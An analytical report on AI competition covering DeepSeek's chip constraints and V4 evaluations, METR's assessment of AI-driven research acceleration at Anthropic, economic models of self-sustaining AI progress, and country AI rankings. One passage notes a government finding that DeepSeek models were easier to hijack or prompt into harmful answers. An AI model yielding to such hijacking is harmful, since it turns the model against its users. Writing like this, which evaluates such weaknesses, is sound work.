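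Huawei's production will not end the shortage soon. ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Huawei rates each chip at about half the speed of an H100 in 8-bit calculations, so the year's output would equal about 380,000 H100s, less than a quarter of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

In September DeepSeek announced that it would send all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash until a larger V4.1 model was ready. It said the smaller model was better, cheaper and faster (DeepSeek, 2026). That may well be true, but the change also freed the chips that had been running V4-Pro. The company still charges half price outside busy hours to spread out demand. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists the new model's output price as $0.60 per million tokens off-peak and $1.20 at peak times.

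DeepSeek was also short of money. The 36Kr report says it began seeking outside investors in April 2026 because it needed to train larger models and keep its staff. By November it had raised 105.5 billion yuan (roughly $15 billion) in a round led by Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*.

### The researchers

News reports often described DeepSeek's staff as young and untested. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined this description in a 2025 study of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, covers 356 people credited on seven papers, including the V4 paper.

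Johnston and Zegart found affiliations for 271 authors, of whom 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, and most of them are now in China. Thirty-one people, whom they call the Key Team, appear on all seven papers. The median author's work had 681 citations, up from 249 a year earlier, though part of the rise comes from citations of DeepSeek's own papers.

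The main conclusion, that China can train researchers of this quality at home, seems sound, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Johnston and Zegart could not trace 85 authors. Depending on where those people worked, the share with purely Chinese careers could be from 41 to 65 percent.

The career histories come from OpenAlex, an automatic catalogue of research papers that can mix up people who share a name. The 2025 study lists Wenfeng Liang, DeepSeek's founder, among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, but he studied at Zhejiang University and is known to have worked only in China. It also lists Boston Children's Hospital as the current employer of a DeepSeek author. Such mistakes would usually add foreign experience and citations that a person does not have, so the share of home-trained researchers may be higher than the study found.

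A list of authors also doesn't show who did the central work or who still works at the company. In V3's paper, 30 of the 197 authors labelled data and 17 worked in business and compliance. DeepSeek has credited people after they left, so a stable Key Team doesn't mean the company has kept all its members. ChinaTalk cites a Chinese newspaper's list of important researchers who went to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and other companies before V4 came out.

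### How far behind V4 was

The most detailed outside test of V4 comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency, NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concludes that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI ran V4 itself, on rented Nvidia chips, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. These are some of the results, in percentages except for the last row:

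| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Expert science questions (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
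| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

- Probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

It then rescaled the abilities so that each 200-point increase triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so it should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

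DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months, based on reasoning tests. ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap felt longer. Epoch AI had earlier found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, close to CAISI's result.

DeepSeek chose which tests to report, whereas CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them use questions that are not public. That makes CAISI's estimate more convincing, but the eight-month figure still depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. It counted five subjects equally, and hacking and abstract puzzles had only one test each, so those two tests made up two fifths of the score. V4 did badly on both. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks.

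V4 beat Opus 4.6, which was two months older, in mathematics, but a single score for overall ability doesn't show this. Strong models score close to 100 on mathematics tests, though, so a real difference between them can be hard to see. The comparison also covers only released models, so it doesn't measure how far DeepSeek was behind the best models inside American companies.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the results of its evaluations. When CAISI tested earlier DeepSeek models in 2025, the announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also stressed that the models were easier to hijack or to prompt into giving harmful answers. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objected that the agency was presenting ordinary weaknesses of open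 models as a national security threat. His criticism applies more to the tone than to the scores, and the 2026 evaluation includes results that favour DeepSeek. V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

Later results are just as mixed. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts who thought it could narrow the gap to weeks. A few days later CAISI and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Hacking was also V4's weakest subject, so K3's results don't show that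 Chinese models are equally far behind in everything.

In its report on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek says the model matches leading closed models on standard agent tests but acknowledges a gap on tasks that need expert scientific knowledge. It also claims the model can complete more than 95 percent of real-world tasks, which is hard to reconcile with that gap. Franzen found that early outside evidence supported the model's value for money more than a lead in intelligence. An October update brought higher scores and shorter answers, according to DeepSeek's description in Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026).

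### Learning from other models

When it released R1, DeepSeek showed how much computing distillation can save. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, and the resulting model scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME. The same Qwen model scored 47 percent when trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, which took much more computing.

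V4 uses a more thorough version. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The final model then wrote its own answers, and the training program compared the probability it gave to every possible next token with the probability a specialist gave:

- Loss = sum over specialists of (weight × difference between the final model's probabilities and the specialist's)

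Reducing this loss makes the final model behave like the mathematics specialist on mathematics and like the coding specialist on code. The method requires the specialists' full probabilities, so it works only with models whose parameters the developer has. A company that distils a rival's closed model can normally use only the text of its answers.

American companies accuse DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation from its models, which its terms forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers, and attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had told the reviewers of a 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's answers, though the web pages it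 collected contained many of them. Others point out that distillation is common in the industry and that American companies also trained on text without asking its owners.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the training data, but 150,000 exchanges would be only about 7 percent of the 2.25 million examples that Olmo 3 was trained to imitate. The exchanges could improve particular skills in post-training, but they could not have supplied V4's general knowledge or the designs that made it cheap to run. The accusations against the other two companies involved many more exchanges, so distillation may explain more of their progress.

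### Open weights

DeepSeek also publishes V4 and V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them. V4-Pro's parameters take up at least 800 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits each. A server with eight Nvidia H200s has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, so a company, university or government with one such server can run a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

The chip shortage in China therefore limits DeepSeek's own service more than it limits the use of its models. CAISI ran V4 on chips that DeepSeek could not legally buy, and an American cloud company can do the same. Serving many people cheaply still takes a lot of hardware. DeepSeek offers help with large installations of V4.1-Flash to organisations that have about 2,000 GPUs.

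Users of an open model can adapt it, but they depend on its developer for the next one, and governments may restrict the use or release of models. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, describe an order from the US Department of Homeland Security that restricts DeepSeek and its models in civilian federal procurement. They say it is unclear how the order will apply to models others have built from DeepSeek's. They also describe a Chinese proposal that would require companies to get government approval before sharing frontier models abroad, but would grant it automatically for open-source technology. Neither measure can remove copies that people have already downloaded.

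## Anthropic: how far computing can replace researchers

Anthropic now uses chips to do part of its engineers' work, the reverse of DeepSeek's use of good engineering to make up for part of its chip shortage. Anthropic's staff have Claude write code, run experiments and analyse results, all of which takes inference compute. The company can therefore expand its research by hiring people or by running more copies of a model, and the same chip can count as hardware or as labour.

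DeepSeek's V4-Pro probably writes about 1,400 tokens per second on one H800, roughly as fast as a thousand people typing at 60 words a minute. But typing is a small part of research, so the value of this output as research labour depends on how much of a researcher's job the model can do well, and on whether enough chips are left over to test its ideas.

### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at this. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the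 use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before that.

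The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic may have understated how good its earlier models were, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

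The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's models now do so well on many of the tests that further improvement is hard to measure.

### What Anthropic removed, and what it told investors

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the deletions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even people who had seen it were unsure what it meant, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

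Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR depends on companies for access, and one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. Both are reasons to expect METR to be too lenient, but its conclusion was less comfortable for Anthropic than the company's own.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

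The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- AI's own work on research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

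Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met both. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic was more cautious with investors. Cotra quotes its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the American public, in which Anthropic wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the first condition covers progress the company expects as well as what it observes, Anthropic could meet it before any measurement shows a doubling.

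### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it considers that figure very uncertain. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the first gains in late 2025.

Other measures of AI's help give larger numbers. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider an overestimate. The effect seems to shrink as the measure gets closer to the final result, from eightfold for code to fourfold for productivity and twofold for the models themselves.

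A gap between productivity and progress is what one would expect if research needs experiments as well as labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

- Rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems, and research compute is the computing power used to run experiments. If AI had really quadrupled the labour, progress would be 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast with no extra compute, close to METR's estimate. If AI had only doubled it, progress would be 1.5 times as fast, and Anthropic would also have needed twice the research compute to double the pace of progress.

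Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy that compute, because more productive researchers have more ideas worth testing. When labour and compute grow at the same rate, the formula attributes 55 percent of the gain to labour. Taking 55 percent of METR's 80 percent gives 44 percent, in line with Tadepalli's claim that AI's own share was below half. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rebut this argument, which concerns the compute used for experiments. Anthropic's total computing power grew quickly in 2026, when it rented SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, but no public figure shows how much of the increase went to research.

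The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, one can credit the resulting speedup to AI or to the chips. Either way, a company with the same AI that could not get the chips would have sped up less.

### AI systems working alone

METR's estimate is for people and AI working together. METR also reports that AI working without human help cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life".

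Tests of models working alone give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues draw on recent system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. The models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they solved few of the complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues add that test questions differ from the problems of training a real language model.

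They also cite two studies of less tightly defined research. In 2025 Chenglei Si and colleagues found that researchers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with people's ideas. In 2026 Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in the models' research taste and execution.

These results fit METR's. A model that is good at well-defined tasks can speed up a team whose members choose the experiments and notice when a result is wrong, even if it cannot yet manage a whole project alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that models are getting better at making these choices too. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models.

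### Substitutes and complements

If a company had ten times as much research labour but no more compute for experiments, how much faster its research would go would depend on whether labour can replace experiments. Researchers with more time might design better small trials and need fewer large ones, in which case labour and compute would be substitutes. Or they might produce more ideas than the company has the compute to test, which would make the two complements.

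Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how far a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. If σ is 2, for example, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads the company to use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. The usual formula keeps σ constant. With E for experimental compute, L for labour and γ for the weight on compute:

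- Research output = (γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Take equal weights of 0.5 and start with one unit of each input, which gives one unit of output. Ten times the labour with the same compute then gives:

- σ = 2, so ρ = 0.5: (0.5 + 0.5 × 10^0.5)² = 2.08² = 4.3
- σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1: 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.8

The difference grows as labour becomes more abundant:

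| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

With an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double output, because testing each idea still requires an experiment. Greenblatt's formula uses a σ of 1 and gives labour slightly more weight than compute.

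METR found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. That does not show that labour and compute are substitutes, because Anthropic was adding compute quickly. A bottleneck would appear only if labour grew much faster than the compute available for experiments.

### An estimate from four companies

To measure the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had divided their resources between people and compute from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and fitted this equation:

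- ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was therefore high, at 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make the two inputs strong substitutes.

But the compute needed for a useful experiment may grow with the size of frontier models. Whitfill and Wu tried an alternative version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. If computation becomes ten times cheaper while frontier training runs become 100 times larger, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much. In the companies' data, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies did not replace experiments with staff. This version gave an elasticity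 of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is close enough to zero to mean that additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

Both versions rely on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The true ratio has probably changed, as it did at the Allen Institute, where the share of computing used for development rose from about half to 82 percent. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that assuming a fixed ratio could badly distort the version based on experiments, because it keeps the number of frontier experiments constant.

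The assumption also puts the same number on both sides of the equation, because the alternative version adjusts for training compute and research compute is just training compute divided by three. Any error in that number makes the fit look better than it is. Whitfill and Wu point out that this adjustment should not have changed the answer if the simpler version were right. The change would normally count against the simpler version, but the shared errors alone could have produced it. With only four companies, the standard errors are probably too small as well.

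It is still plausible that experiments must grow with models, because some methods that work on small models fail on large ones. But the data aren't enough to tell whether σ is above or below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

The answer would matter most if AI could do everything a researcher does. Whitfill and Wu model that case with a fixed supply of chips. A is the quality of the algorithms, and research effort comes from the formula with constant elasticity:

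- Rate of improvement in A is proportional to A^φ × (research effort)^λ

If σ is above 1, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and progress can keep accelerating as long as φ + λ is greater than 1. Earlier estimates suggest this is possible. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and only a φ greater than 1 would keep progress accelerating. But if φ were that high, human researchers alone would already have been enough for runaway progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

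### When progress would sustain itself

Cotra notes that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a similar conclusion about AI that improves itself without people. Both extrapolations hold only if each improvement speeds up the next enough to keep the process going.

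Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much is enough. By self-sustaining acceleration they mean that AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. It occurs when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- Return to research: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. They put this at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
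- Capability gained from efficiency: about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement. They took this from the relation between models' scores and training compute, on the assumption that better algorithms help as much as more compute.
- Research effort gained from capability: how much more research a company gets done for each additional ECI point. They had almost no evidence for this number.

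The first two multiply to 6.5, so the third has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Following the loop once shows why:

- Efficiency triples, which adds 6.5 × ln 3 = 7.1 ECI points.
- At the threshold, 7.1 points multiply research effort by e^(7.1 ÷ 6.5) = 3.
- Three times the effort is just enough to triple efficiency again in the next year, with no new staff or chips.

If each point added more than this, every tripling would take less time than the one before.

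For a rough idea of the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. If it now makes them four times as productive, the gain per point is:

- 4^(1 ÷ 16) = 1.09, or 9 percent

This is below the threshold. To reach 15 percent per point over the same period, AI would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive.

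But the 9 percent is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine of the 16 points, the gain per point would already have reached the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Anson Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated gain of 9 percent.

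However, the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it measures engineers' productivity, which is only part of research effort. If the true gain were twofold, it would be just over 4 percent per point, below either threshold.

Research spending provides another check. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the gain in research effort per point equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, times a factor that earlier work estimates at 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 percent threshold. No company publishes this share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have been 1 percent or less at the start.

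Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reached a similarly uncertain answer using a different method. In this model, AI has to improve in two ways at once. It has to do more kinds of research task, or the remaining human tasks will limit progress, and it has to use less compute per task, or a fixed number of chips will provide too little compute for each one. Acceleration became self-sustaining in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency improved. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, so 49 percent may be too high.

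Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. Suppose half the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one it cannot. However good the improvements are, they can at most halve the compute needed. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and METR's doubling could be one.

The companies hold the data that would settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the division of research spending, the growth of algorithmic efficiency in each laboratory, and the share of technical advances that models produce. They also suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more simply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, but these were among the things the company removed.

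Most of this analysis comes from a small group of people. Cunningham, Whitfill and Cotra all work at METR, so agreement among these sources is weaker support than agreement among separate teams would be.

### What headcount still measures

The number of researchers at a company used to be a reasonable guide to how much research it could do, but it becomes a worse guide as AI does more of the work. Suppose AI makes one company's 1,000 researchers four times as productive and another company's 2,000 researchers one and a half times as productive. The smaller company then has the equivalent of 4,000 researchers, and the larger one has the equivalent of 3,000.

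To correct the count, an analyst would need to know how good a company's internal models are and how much inference compute it gives its researchers, but companies publish neither. Adding all of a company's chips to its headcount would not work, because a chip running an AI researcher can't also run that researcher's experiments.

People who can do what AI cannot become more important. In Tadepalli's model, the human tasks limit how much research a company can do even with unlimited computing for AI researchers:

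- Maximum research = human researchers × (1 ÷ share of tasks only people can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ describes how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If half the tasks require people, the maximum is 5.9 times what the researchers could do alone; if a tenth do, it is about 370 times. In both cases, doubling the number of people who can do those tasks doubles the maximum. A total count of engineers doesn't show how many people can do them, and the tasks change with each new model.

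This also affects what a company gains when it hires a rival's researcher. Someone who leaves Anthropic for a company with weaker models and fewer chips brings their judgement but leaves the AI labour behind. A talent count records the move as one researcher lost and one gained, although the same person may get much less done in the new job.

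## Ranking countries by adding up the inputs

Governments often want to know which country leads in AI, so research institutes combine figures on many inputs into one score per country, called a composite index. The institutes have to decide how much each input counts and whether plenty of one can make up for a lack of another. In June 2025, the Belfer Center at Harvard published an index that rates 25 countries in five technologies, including AI. It is a good example because the report gives its weights, sources and formula.

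### How the Belfer Center scores AI

The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) divides AI into eight components, called pillars. Chip manufacturing is not among them because the index ranks semiconductors separately.

| Pillar | Weight | What it counts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic resources | 20% | Private funding for AI | OECD |
| Human capital | 20% | AI publications | OECD, Australian Strategic Policy Institute |
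| Algorithms | 15% | Notable machine learning models | Stanford's AI Index |
| Computing power | 15% | Ranked supercomputers | TOP500 list |
| Data | 15% | Internet users, and broadband per person | CIA, Statista, World Bank |
| Accuracy of top models | 10% | How often a country's language models beat others in tests | Stanford's HELM Lite |
| Global player | 2.5% | Part in AI summits, safety guidelines and initiatives | Lists of members and signatories |
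| Regulatory | 2.5% | AI laws passed from 2016 to 2023 | Stanford's AI Index |

Publications and supercomputers have no common unit, so the researchers put every figure on a scale from 0 to 1 before adding:

- Normalised score = (country's figure − lowest figure) ÷ (highest figure − lowest figure)
- AI score = 100 × sum of (weight × normalised score)

The leading country on a pillar scores 1 and the last scores 0. Where a country had not published a figure, the researchers estimated one from variables such as its GDP and population.

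They illustrate the sum with an imaginary country that scores between 0.02 and 0.07 on seven pillars and 0.54 on "global player", which covers attending summits and signing declarations. Its total is 6.10 out of 100, and 1.35 of that comes from "global player". A pillar with a weight of 2.5 percent therefore supplies more than a fifth of the score, more than funding and algorithms together. This can happen because the leading country sets the top of each scale. If one country has far more private funding than the rest, the others all score close to zero on funding, and their totals differ mostly because of things that are easier to acquire.

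### The results and the measures behind them

The United States comes first by a wide margin, with China and Europe roughly tied behind it. The United States leads in economic resources, computing power, algorithms and the accuracy of its models, while China leads in human capital and data. China has much more funding than Europe, but the two do about equally well in computing power and algorithms.

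"Europe" here is the sum of seven countries, including Britain and Turkey. No company or government can direct all seven countries' money, chips and researchers at one project, so the total overstates what Europe could build. The Belfer Center's companion report on France, *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025), ranks the country sixth in AI on its own.

Several of the measures are poor proxies for the inputs. China leads in data partly because of its numbers of internet users and broadband lines, but these don't measure how much text its developers can train on. The publication count puts Europe ahead of the United States in human capital, and Rosenbach and colleagues acknowledge that this count omits practical skill and the work of companies. They measure funding by venture capital, plus $2.16 billion from Chinese government-guided funds, which leaves out what large companies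 such as Meta spend from their own profits.

The measure of computing power matters most for the comparison with China. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers whose owners submit a test result, and many companies never submit their AI clusters. The November 2023 list had 161 American machines and 104 Chinese ones, which would give China a score of about 0.65. Epoch AI's count of AI chips by location, with 10 percent in China and 72 percent in the United States, would give it 0.14. At a weight of 15 percent, switching measures alone would lower China's total by almost 8 points out of 100, though the two counts are from different years.

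The index gives a quarter of its weight to finished models, under "algorithms" and "accuracy of top models", so it measures more than inputs. It relies mainly on data from 2023, before DeepSeek released V3, which may be why France appears alongside China as a distant runner-up to the United States in accurate models.

### Changing the weights and the formula

In a simplified example, Country A has most of the chips, and Country B has more researchers and data. Which country ranks higher depends heavily on the method used to combine these inputs.

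| | Human capital | Computing power | Algorithms | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50 | 90 | 70 | 40 |
| Country B | 100 | 10 | 60 | 100 |

The Belfer Center's weights for these pillars are 20, 15, 15 and 15 percent, a ratio of 4 to 3 to 3 to 3. With those weights, Country B wins:

- A = (4 × 50 + 3 × 90 + 3 × 70 + 3 × 40) ÷ 13 = 62
- B = (4 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 3 × 60 + 3 × 100) ÷ 13 = 70

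If an analyst thinks computing power should count twice as much, its weight rises from 3 to 6 and Country A wins 67 to 59, even though neither country has changed.

The analyst could also keep the original weights and multiply the scores instead of adding them. Each weight then becomes a power:

- A = (50⁴ × 90³ × 70³ × 40³)^(1 ÷ 13) = 59
- B = (100⁴ × 10³ × 60³ × 100³)^(1 ÷ 13) = 52

Country A ranks first again. The methods' results differ even more if Country B loses its remaining chips. Its added score falls only from 70 to 68, still ahead of Country A, while its multiplied score falls to zero.

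Adding hides the shortage because the weights set a fixed rate at which one input can make up for another. In the Belfer Center's index, three points of human capital always make up for four points of computing power, whether a country has a million chips or none. Rosenbach and colleagues say that limited computing power is holding back India's and Brazil's strengths in people and data, but their formula still gives both countries full credit for those strengths. Users of the online version can change the weights, but the formula still adds the inputs instead of multiplying them.

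The choice of formula determines how far one input can substitute for another, as the elasticity does in estimates of how far computing can replace researchers. Adding treats the inputs as perfect substitutes, while multiplying corresponds to an elasticity of 1. Multiplying is closer to how training works, since the 6ND rule multiplies model size by the amount of training data, and a model with no data learns nothing. The United Nations switched from adding to multiplying in its Human Development Index in 2010, so that a high income could no longer fully offset poor health or schooling.

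But multiplying can score a country too low. A country with no chips at home can still have AI, because its companies can rent chips abroad or download an open-weight model. The Belfer Center's scale would also need to change, because it gives the last country on any pillar exactly zero. Multiplying would make that country's whole score zero, even if it were only slightly behind the next.

### Ding's index of 2018

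Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early attempt at such an index in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018). He wanted to check claims that China was about to overtake the United States. His AI Potential Index covered four drivers. He measured each by a country's share of the world total, and averaged the shares when a driver had more than one measure.

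| Driver | Measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production, funding for makers of reprogrammable chips | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts, papers presented at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial AI sector | Number of companies, investment, start-up funding | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

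China scored about half as much as the United States and led only in data. The ranking does not depend much on weighting the inputs equally, since data would have to make up 64 percent of the index for China to rank first.

Multiplying these scores gives China 15 and the United States 25, which raises China from 53 to 60 percent of the American score. China gains because America scored lowest on mobile phone users, the measure used for data, and a low score on one measure greatly reduces a product. Yet few people would say that America's AI industry was short of data in 2018. A better formula can therefore make the result worse if one of the measures is bad.

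### Stanford's tool and other rankings

The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI takes a broader approach. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes 42 indicators in eight pillars. The tool's makers set default weights after consulting a panel of experts, and users can change them. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extends the data through 2024 and uses fewer indicators. According to AI Spectrum India, the scores now come from 23 indicators in seven pillars, one of which, "talent", combines education, workforce and diversity.

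Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* gives the new scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India and 17.24 for South Korea. The tool measures how active a country is in AI, and its pillars include public opinion and government policy. India's third place would be surprising if the tool ranked countries by their ability to build frontier models.

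The choice of pillars can change a country's rank. France came sixth in the 2024 edition with the default settings. The Belfer Center report on France says the country came fourth, behind the United States, China and Britain, but that ranking uses only four of the eight pillars.

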